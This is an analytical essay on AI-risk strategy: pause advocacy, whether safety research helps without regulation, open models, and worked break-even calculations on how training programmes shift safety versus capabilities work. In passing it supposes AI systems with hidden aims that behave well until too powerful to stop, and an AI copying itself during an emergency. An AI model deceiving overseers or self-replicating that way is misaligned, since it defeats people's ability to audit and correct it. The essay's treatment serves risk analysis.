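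Another objection to pause campaigns is that a politician who hears the warning may react like Karnofsky's friend and want his own country to build powerful AI first. Some campaigners answer that companies and governments already know how powerful AI could be. The American public, at least, seems to favor caution over racing. In the poll reported by the Associated Press, about 8 in 10 adults thought keeping AI under human control was highly important for the government, while slightly under half thought the same of competing with China on AI. But Trump resists a slowdown because he expects China to gain from it, and he has far more influence over policy than ordinary voters do. So outreach to the public looks fairly safe, but outreach to a few officials looks riskier, even though they could do the most good if they understood the warning.

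The Cato Institute warns that a government with the power to shut down a model for safety could use that power against a company whose chatbot says things officials dislike. It proposes a narrow, measurable threshold and a judge who hears both sides. These protections would slow the response to an emergency, which could matter a lot if an AI system were copying itself in the meantime.

### Whether safety research needs advocacy

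*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post from 2026, argues that safety research can backfire when no law forces companies to use it. Its reasoning depends on four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
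- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt new safety measures more than reckless ones do.

Suppose researchers invent a valuable but slow safety test. A cautious company that adopts it falls behind a reckless one that ignores it, and the reckless company attracts the investors. That company then uses its better AI to improve its next model, which widens the gap. If regulators impose the test on everyone, both companies slow down and neither gains an advantage. The post concludes that strong research with weak policy is worse than weak research with weak policy, and recommends moving money and people into lobbying and advocacy.

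An invented example shows when this is true. Two companies are equally likely to build the first powerful AI. The cautious company's system would cause a disaster 20% of the time and the reckless company's 60%, so the overall risk is 40%. A new safety method halves the cautious company's risk to 10% but slows it down. If it now wins only a third of the time, the overall risk rises to about 43%, and the research has done harm. If it still wins 45% of the time, the overall risk falls to about 38%. The method raises the overall risk only if the cautious company's chance of winning drops below 40%. If a law makes both companies use the method, and this halves the risk from each without changing their chances of winning, the overall risk falls to 20%.

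So it matters how much caution holds a company back. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research compute on safety in the sample week mentioned earlier. Moving all of it to capabilities would give the company about 4% more research effort and let it reach each new level of ability about two weeks sooner. Anthropic thinks 6% is an underestimate. If the true share were 20%, the gain would be about seven weeks, which could decide a close race, but not most races. Caution can also hold a company back in ways that don't involve compute. A failed test can delay a release for months. Another example, from the post, is Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. Even so, according to the post, the leading companies' capabilities are still similar despite their different attitudes to safety.

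METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's own progress gives some support to the premise that the leader will pull away. But by Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, the feedback from AI to AI progress is still too weak to sustain itself, so a lead of a few weeks need not grow without limit. The premise will be more convincing if the feedback gets stronger.

Reckless companies are more dangerous almost by definition, but the premise about who adopts safety measures may be the weakest. Companies throughout the industry train their models on human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, because customers prefer the result. The premise therefore holds only for methods that cost more than they earn. The post considers the possibility that even the worst companies adopt some safety measures, and limited adoption can be enough. If the reckless company in the example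 voluntarily cut its risk from 60% to 50%, the research would lower the overall risk unless the cautious company's chance of winning fell below a quarter.

These doubts weaken the claim that research does harm by itself, but not the case for enforcement. In the invented example, a law halves the risk, while voluntary adoption changes it by only a few points in either direction. Advocacy also needs research, because the FRONTIER Act would require audits, and auditors can't check for hidden aims until someone devises a reliable test. Without one, a successful campaign would produce a law that companies could formally comply with even if their AI systems had hidden aims.

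Sterri and Skjelbred discuss a second argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety work can backfire. The argument is that preventing small accidents removes warnings that might persuade the public to support a ban, so it might be better to let some happen and campaign on them. The cyber incidents of 2026 got lawmakers' attention, but they had not led to a comprehensive federal law by early December. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt the strategy for other reasons. Companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed, a large one may come too late, and a deceptive system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. Letting people be hurt for the sake of a campaign is also very hard to justify.

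### Wide knowledge as a guard against concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free online AI course fast.ai, thinks some of the rules that frightened people ask for would make matters worse. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he opposed proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in effect limit the public to a restricted product, while large companies, governments and anyone who stole a copy would have full access to the models.

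Howard argued that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, this arrangement would give a few people enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study, modify and build on the models, so that society could defend itself. In his view, giving many people technical training lowers the risk, because a population that understands AI is harder to dominate. A permanent dictatorship supported by AI could count as an existential catastrophe even if humans kept control of the AI systems.

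But teaching AI skills widely also increases the number of people able to misuse AI. In Sterri and Skjelbred's account, the risk of misuse depends on how available the technology is and how many skilled people are willing to use it for harm. Howard's proposal would make AI more available, and mass technical training would increase the number of skilled people. If one trained person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a programme that taught ten million would train ten of them. The other 9,999,990 would offer some protection, but only where defence is about as easy as attack. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. One person who used AI to design a dangerous virus could therefore do great harm before millions of well-meaning people could respond.

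Howard's argument also has little bearing on loss of control. Giving a million people copies of a model with hidden aims doesn't make those aims safer, though it lets more researchers look for them.

A country could teach its citizens how models are trained and how they fail, so that they can challenge claims by companies or ministers, and still restrict access to the few models that could help someone make a biological weapon. That would give up part of what Howard wanted, because even citizens who understand how these models work would have to trust the people who can inspect them. Independent auditors who publish their findings would reduce this problem, provided that neither the companies nor the government chooses them.

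## How analysts have weighed the gains against the harms

Brian Tomasik is one of the few analysts who have judged education as a whole. He called general education double-edged because it speeds up technology as well as wisdom. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he sees a similar problem with popularising science. A good public lecture helps people think about what is coming, but it may also lead some of them into research, where they make discoveries faster than society can handle. Tomasik guesses that the benefits still outweigh the harms for pure subjects such as mathematics and ecology, but he finds the question "murkier" for computer science, neuroscience and AI.

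He is more confident about interdisciplinary teaching that includes philosophy. In his view, the social sciences and humanities help people cooperate and consider which futures they want, while the hard sciences teach them to think clearly. He also wants reflective people to understand technology in depth, so his ideal student might well be able to train a neural network. But he thinks these arguments should change individual decisions only a little. For example, someone advising a cousin might lean slightly more towards physics with philosophy and away from electrical engineering.

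Teaching caution can backfire if it reaches only some people. Tomasik worries that if the engineers chasing breakthroughs keep up their pace while everyone else slows down to think, the thoughtful people will be less likely to win the race. A course that persuaded only the most careful engineers to leave AI companies would have the same effect.

Tomasik's main goal is to reduce suffering, and he would replace "risk" with "suffering" in the definition of differential intellectual progress. He would consider it a disaster if humanity survived, kept control of AI and spread misery across space. His conclusions therefore don't apply perfectly to existential risk.

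### Fractions or absolute numbers

Tomasik also asks whether an outcome depends on the fraction of people who want something or on how many people want it. His example is shelters where a few people could survive a global disaster. Many altruists support such shelters, but he probably opposes them because survivors might go on to settle space and spread suffering there. Suppose the work done on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. If education turns 10 supporters and 1 opponent into 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, the difference rises from 9 to 900, and the shelters get a hundred times as much work. The same education wouldn't change the result of an election, because the fractions stay the same.

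Neither case exactly fits safety and capabilities researchers, who don't cancel each other out, as opponents and supporters of shelters might, and don't vote on the result. A better question is how much safety work people can finish before powerful AI arrives.

Let *S* be the number of safety workers and *C* the number of capabilities workers, and suppose that building advanced AI takes a fixed amount of capabilities work, *W*, measured in worker-years. AI then arrives after *W*/*C* years, and by that time the safety workers have done

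$$S \times \frac{W}{C} = W \times \frac{S}{C}$$

worker-years of their own. Since *W* is fixed, the total depends only on the ratio of safety workers to capabilities workers. Now suppose education adds *s* people to safety and *c* people to capabilities. The ratio rises if

$$\frac{S+s}{C+c} > \frac{S}{C}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{s}{c} > \frac{S}{C}.$$

If risk depends on this ratio, a programme lowers the risk when safety workers make up a larger share of the people it adds than of the existing workforce. Only people who would not have joined otherwise count towards *s* and *c*.

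In an invented example, 1,000 people work on AI safety and 100,000 on capabilities, and advanced AI takes a million worker-years of capabilities work to build. A new training programme adds 150 people to safety and 2,000 to capabilities. Although more than nine in ten recruits go into capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers rises from 1% to about 1.13%. Advanced AI arrives after 9.8 years instead of 10, but the total safety work done by then rises from 10,000 worker-years to about 11,275. With the same 2,000 capabilities recruits, 20 safety recruits would have been enough to keep that total at 10,000.

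The threshold rises as the safety field grows. If there are eight capabilities researchers for every technical safety researcher, which is a rough guess, a programme would need more than one safety recruit for every eight in capabilities to meet the threshold. A specialised fellowship such as MATS easily meets it, but an ordinary computer science degree probably doesn't.

A programme's ratio depends on the job market as well as its syllabus, because graduates go where there are jobs. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) recasts the alignment problem as one of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technological development. If governments or donors funded more safety jobs, an unchanged course could cross the threshold.

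### When extra people can't replace time

A broad programme might make both fields larger. If each grew by 2%, there would be 1,020 safety workers and 102,000 capabilities workers. The ratio would stay at 1%, and the safety workers would complete the same 10,000 worker-years in 9.8 years instead of 10.

Whether the lost time matters depends on how far people can divide the work. Research is parallel if many people can do different parts at once, and serial if each step has to wait for the one before. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that work on "friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe for humanity, is probably more serial than work on dangerous AI. He expected safety to need more mathematics and insight, while other developers could combine many separate pieces and rely on computing power. Slower economic growth would then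 help, because it would give safety researchers more years. He would have preferred dangerous AI to arrive in 2055 rather than 2035.

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow. He was not proposing that anyone cause a recession. The argument also applies to technical training, which speeds up research of every kind too. One reader asked whether, by the same reasoning, a world with stupider politicians or an anti-intellectual culture would have a better chance.

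Nate Soares uses a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, for example with 180 researchers working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years would leave alignment unfinished when AGI arrives, even if the project also completed all 900 years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that such projects advance safety more than capabilities.

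The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose that one line of safety theory takes 9.9 years, however many people work on it. Without the training programme, researchers finish it five weeks before advanced AI arrives, but with the programme they finish five weeks after, despite the extra 1,275 worker-years of safety work.

This reversal happens only if the theory takes between 9.8 and 10 years. If it takes 8, researchers finish it either way, and if it takes 15, they fail either way. Nobody knows the true figure, so it makes more sense to ask how a programme changes the odds. Suppose the serial part is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 40 years, and the parallel part needs between 1,000 and a million worker-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the two requirements are independent and researchers must meet both before AI arrives, the chances of success are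 as follows.

| Programme | Safety workers | Capabilities workers | Years until AI | Safety worker-years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 150 to safety, 2,000 to capabilities | 1,150 | 102,000 | 9.8 | 11,275 | 8.6% |
| Both fields grow by 2% | 1,020 | 102,000 | 9.8 | 10,000 | 8.2% |

Serial research raises the number of safety recruits the programme needs to break even from 20 to about 68. The programme has 150, so it still helps, but enlarging both fields equally does slight harm.

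### Objections to the serial argument

One of Yudkowsky's readers listed the claims that his argument required, put the chance that all of them were true at less than 1%, and added that the effect would be small even if they were. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look nearly impossible by dividing one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. A sceptic could have done this to the moon landing. Yudkowsky's reply is a fair objection to the reader's method, but it provides no evidence that safety research is especially serial.

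Other readers pointed out that peer review and similar institutions already help people divide up work that looks serial, which has let mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Someone also argued that slower growth would only delay the outcome if it slowed all research equally. Safety research was so small in 2013 that a little extra money or talent could have made a large difference to it, whereas chip research already had plenty of both. This is another form of the break-even rule, because 20 extra people would enlarge a field of 100 by 20% but a field of 10,000 by only 0.2%.

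*Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts Yudkowsky's assumption about safety research but draws the opposite conclusion. In a more productive economy, each researcher gets more done in a career before a beginner has to replace her. A self-driving car, for example, would free the hours she now spends in traffic. She can therefore take a line of thought further by herself, which helps serial work most.

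That defence of growth doesn't cover a programme that only adds people, because they work in parallel. But it does favour better teaching, since a student who reaches the research frontier at 24 instead of 27 has three more years to build on her own ideas.

Some steps in capabilities research must also happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results, avoid repeating work and put the pieces together. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools can shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator lets engineers test many changes to the production line at once. In Trammell's model, progress depends on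 whichever is scarcer at the time, research effort or the technology for dividing it up.

Trammell thinks a lack of research effort has usually been the tighter limit in the past, but researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be divided. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and noting when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Running the same experiment with a safety problem and comparing the results would test Yudkowsky's assumption more directly than anything his readers offered. The comparison would still leave out safety problems that nobody can yet define well enough to give to an agent.

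Soares is most concerned about serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Many people could study an AI system's behaviour at the same time, but he thinks safety also needs new concepts of the kind Einstein developed for general relativity. In his reading of history, a scientific field often trains a generation on slightly wrong ideas, and those students then know enough to replace the ideas with better ones. If he is right, education is part of the serial work, because teachers can't train the second generation until the first has discovered what is wrong with today's ideas. Doubling the number of places on a course therefore wouldn't halve the time this takes.

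One critic replied that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can go much faster in wartime. Another person answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's view for the sake of discussion and asks for techniques that would let more people share the work. If such techniques exist, teaching them might help more than recruiting more theorists.

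### Diminishing returns and unequal talent

The simple rule also assumes that doubling a field doubles its progress. Let *a* be the percentage by which safety progress rises when the safety workforce grows by 1%, and let *b* be the same figure for capabilities. For small additions, the break-even rule becomes

$$\frac{s}{c} > \frac{b}{a} \times \frac{S}{C}.$$

If extra safety workers are only half as effective at speeding up their field as extra capabilities workers (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 1), the programme needs about 40 safety recruits instead of 20 to break even. This could happen if there are too few experienced researchers to supervise the newcomers. The number could also be lower, because computing power limits capabilities research more than it limits some kinds of safety research. If *a* is two thirds and *b* is one third, as in the earlier examples about research labour, 10 safety recruits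 are enough.

The invented example also keeps the workforce the same size for ten years, which exaggerates the lost time. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and *b* is one third, a capabilities workforce 2% larger would bring AI forward by about two days, compared with ten weeks in the invented example. Losing two days is unlikely to determine whether researchers finish a theory in time, so the serial argument is a weak objection to most individual training programmes. It matters more for a change that brings AI forward by months or years.

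Differences in ability can be much larger than any of these corrections. If beginners in both fields do a tenth as much as experienced staff, the comparison between the fields doesn't change. But if only the safety beginners are that ineffective, the 150 recruits count as 15, and the programme falls below the break-even point. Safety organisations seem to find it hard to use beginners, which is why they turn so many away, but AI agents may also be making beginners less useful in capabilities work.

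If one of the 2,000 people who went into capabilities had an idea that saved the whole field a year, advanced AI would arrive after 8.8 years. The larger safety workforce would still complete about 10,125 worker-years by then, slightly more than without the programme, but it would have lost well over a year. An equally good idea in safety might save a year of serial work instead. Course organisers can't predict who will have such ideas, so they have good reason to care about what their strongest students choose to do.

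### What a lost month costs

Safety researchers can also speed up capabilities by accident, as they did by helping to develop training on human feedback. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from 2023, a commenter estimated how much this side effect matters by multiplying three guesses:

- The number of safety researchers is between 1% and 10% of the number of AI researchers.
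- A safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities about 10% as much as someone who works on them directly.
- Bringing capabilities forward by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month's extra progress in safety research does good.

The product is between 1% and 10%, so the side effects would cancel at most a tenth of the benefit of the safety work. After further corrections, the commenter thought 1% was more realistic. Many people in the safety community would raise the second guess to 100%, and some would go as high as 1,000% for useful safety work. At that figure, the side effects would cancel the whole benefit even if safety researchers were only 1% of the field.

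The third guess greatly affects the break-even rule, which counts only safety research. Lost time also hurts everyone else preparing for powerful AI, such as officials drafting laws or companies repairing their security. In the invented example, the programme adds safety work worth about 18 months at the old pace and brings AI forward by 2.4 months. If losing each of those months does as much harm as losing ten months of safety progress, the total loss is about 24 months. The programme then does more harm than good, and would need 200 safety recruits to break even.

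The same commenter thought that research accounted for less than 30% of progress towards powerful AI. The rest included better chips, experience with products and growth in people's skills. At 30%, the 2,000 capabilities recruits would bring AI forward by only about three weeks. That would mean losing seven months of safety progress, so the programme would help after all, and 60 safety recruits would be enough to break even.

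The number of safety recruits this imaginary programme needs therefore ranges from 10 to 200, depending on which assumption changes. The choice of figure doesn't change the result for a fellowship that sends most of its alumni into safety, which passes at both figures, or for a course that sends nobody, which fails at both. It matters most for programmes in between, such as a machine learning degree with one good module on safety.

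### Making people more intelligent

Cognitive enhancement, or improving people's mental abilities by biological or other means, raises the same problem in a stronger form. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that more intelligent people would probably build superintelligent machines sooner, but would also be better at the control problem, which is how to keep such a machine from acting against its makers.

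Bostrom separates two kinds of risk to judge the effect of speed. A state risk lasts as long as people stay in a dangerous condition. Humanity runs some risk of an asteroid strike every year until it learns to deflect asteroids, so faster progress reduces the total. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and hurrying doesn't reduce it. Someone who runs across a minefield is no safer than someone who walks, and has less time to look for mines. If creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk, extra time to prepare is valuable.

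Enhancement would use up some of that time, but Bostrom gives a reason it could still help. People who build AI can rely partly on trial and error and on faster computers. Those who want to control a superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they depend more on foresight and careful reasoning. Greater intelligence might therefore speed up work on control more than it speeds up work on capabilities.

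Education would have the same advantage only if it improved people's reasoning more than their ability to build AI. A course on logic or the history of scientific mistakes might do that, but a course on training larger models faster probably wouldn't. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that humanity has plenty of technical talent that safety research could eventually recruit, but much less unused philosophical talent. This supports Tomasik's preference for teaching philosophy, if courses can produce good philosophers and not only people who have read some philosophy.

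Time is the main difficulty with enhancement. One person in the discussion of Soares's note thought there could be highly enhanced adults in 30 years. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* replied that the argument is much weaker if AI arrives sooner, and that working directly on alignment seems more practical. The commenter also feared very intelligent people who were still tribal and biased, and wanted research on moral enhancement to come first. Teaching children involves a similar delay. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will finish a first degree in about 2042, so lessons for young children can affect the safety workforce only if powerful AI is still far away.

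### Whether faster progress used to help

Nearly everything so far assumes that it is worse for powerful AI to arrive earlier. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats this as obvious for anyone who thinks misaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The post criticises an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about "overhang", meaning abilities that AI systems could already have but nobody has drawn out yet. Christiano had warned that holding back an improvement might make people underestimate AI for longer, making change faster and more abrupt when they found out.

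A commenter who defended this reasoning suggested that if AI looked a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because progress also depends on investment, computing power and training people, and these would speed up by less than a year. People would lose a year now and get half a year back later. The gain would equal the loss if each later year were twice as useful for safety. The commenter thought later years were more useful because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and society would take the danger more seriously.

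On this view, faster progress probably went from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The commenter suggested that if GPT-3 had existed in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018, but later improvements would have been slower, giving the world more time to respond. The advantage of speeding up early shrinks as powerful AI gets closer, because less time is left for a later slowdown to make up for it. The commenter admitted that the turning point might look later in hindsight if good safety work needs more capable systems than those of 2023.

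The post's defenders agreed there was a turning point but placed it around GPT-2, a year earlier. They thought that without the publicity GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave to very large models, researchers might have concentrated on methods that are easier to control.

There is a little evidence against the idea that progress now slows progress later. Someone at AI Impacts described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, which found no sign that a large advance slowed later improvement. But the data were limited and the statistics informal. Most of the technologies were also still improving at a steady rate, so the findings may not apply once the easy improvements run out.

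In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik is sceptical of this type of argument, which Bostrom calls "second-guessing", and describes Bostrom as sceptical too. If slowing a technology is good because it leaves time to think, and speeding it up is good because people then notice the danger, someone can defend any speed. The GPT-3 comment partly escapes this criticism because it gives quantities that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if faster progress took away a year now and gave back only a month later, the later time would have to be twelve times as valuable to make up for the loss.

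If the commenter is right, the same technical course could have lowered the risk in 2010 but could raise it in 2026. The argument also favours safety training, because students do most of their research some years after the lessons. Those who begin this year would do that research when it is more valuable, as long as they finish before powerful AI arrives.

### The verdicts side by side

Most of these analysts were not writing about education, so the table below lists the kind of teaching or change each had in mind.

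| Analyst | Teaching or change | Verdict | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk | Education in general | Double-edged | Whether wisdom or technology gains more |
| Tomasik | Popularising AI | Unclear | How many listeners become builders |
| Tomasik | Cross-disciplinary and philosophical education | Good | People become more reflective on all sides, including those building AI |
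| Yudkowsky | Faster economic growth | Probably bad | Safety research is more serial than capabilities research |
| *Economic growth and parallelization of work* | Faster economic growth | Better for serial work | Each researcher gets more done in a career |
| Soares | Safety work that also advances capabilities | Usually bad | Serial research is the bottleneck |
| Commenter on side effects, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* | Ordinary safety research | Good | It speeds up capabilities only slightly |
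| Commenter on GPT-3, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* | Faster AI progress | Good until about 2020, probably bad since | Time close to powerful AI is worth more |
| Bostrom | Cognitive enhancement | Could help | Control depends more on foresight than building AI does |
| Karnofsky | Raising awareness of AI risk | Good on balance | Otherwise almost nobody would worry |
| Nielsen | Talking about AI risk | Harmful by 2021 | It drew gifted people into building AGI |

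The arguments about research are mostly based on numbers of workers or years, and they leave out education's effect on politics. A rough calculation suggests that this omission is serious. A programme that enlarged the capabilities workforce by 2% would bring AI forward by about two days at recent growth rates. If the same programme also made a six-month international pause one percentage point more likely, it would add about two days of expected delay, which would cancel the loss.

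Teaching ministers about AI could also speed up its arrival. If it raised the chance of a national crash programme by one percentage point, and that programme would bring AI forward by a year, the expected loss would be nearly four days. That figure doesn't include the added risk if competing countries took fewer precautions, as they might. Nobody can measure a course's effect on the probability of a treaty or a crash programme to within one percentage point, so the part of the calculation that analysts can do best may be the least important.
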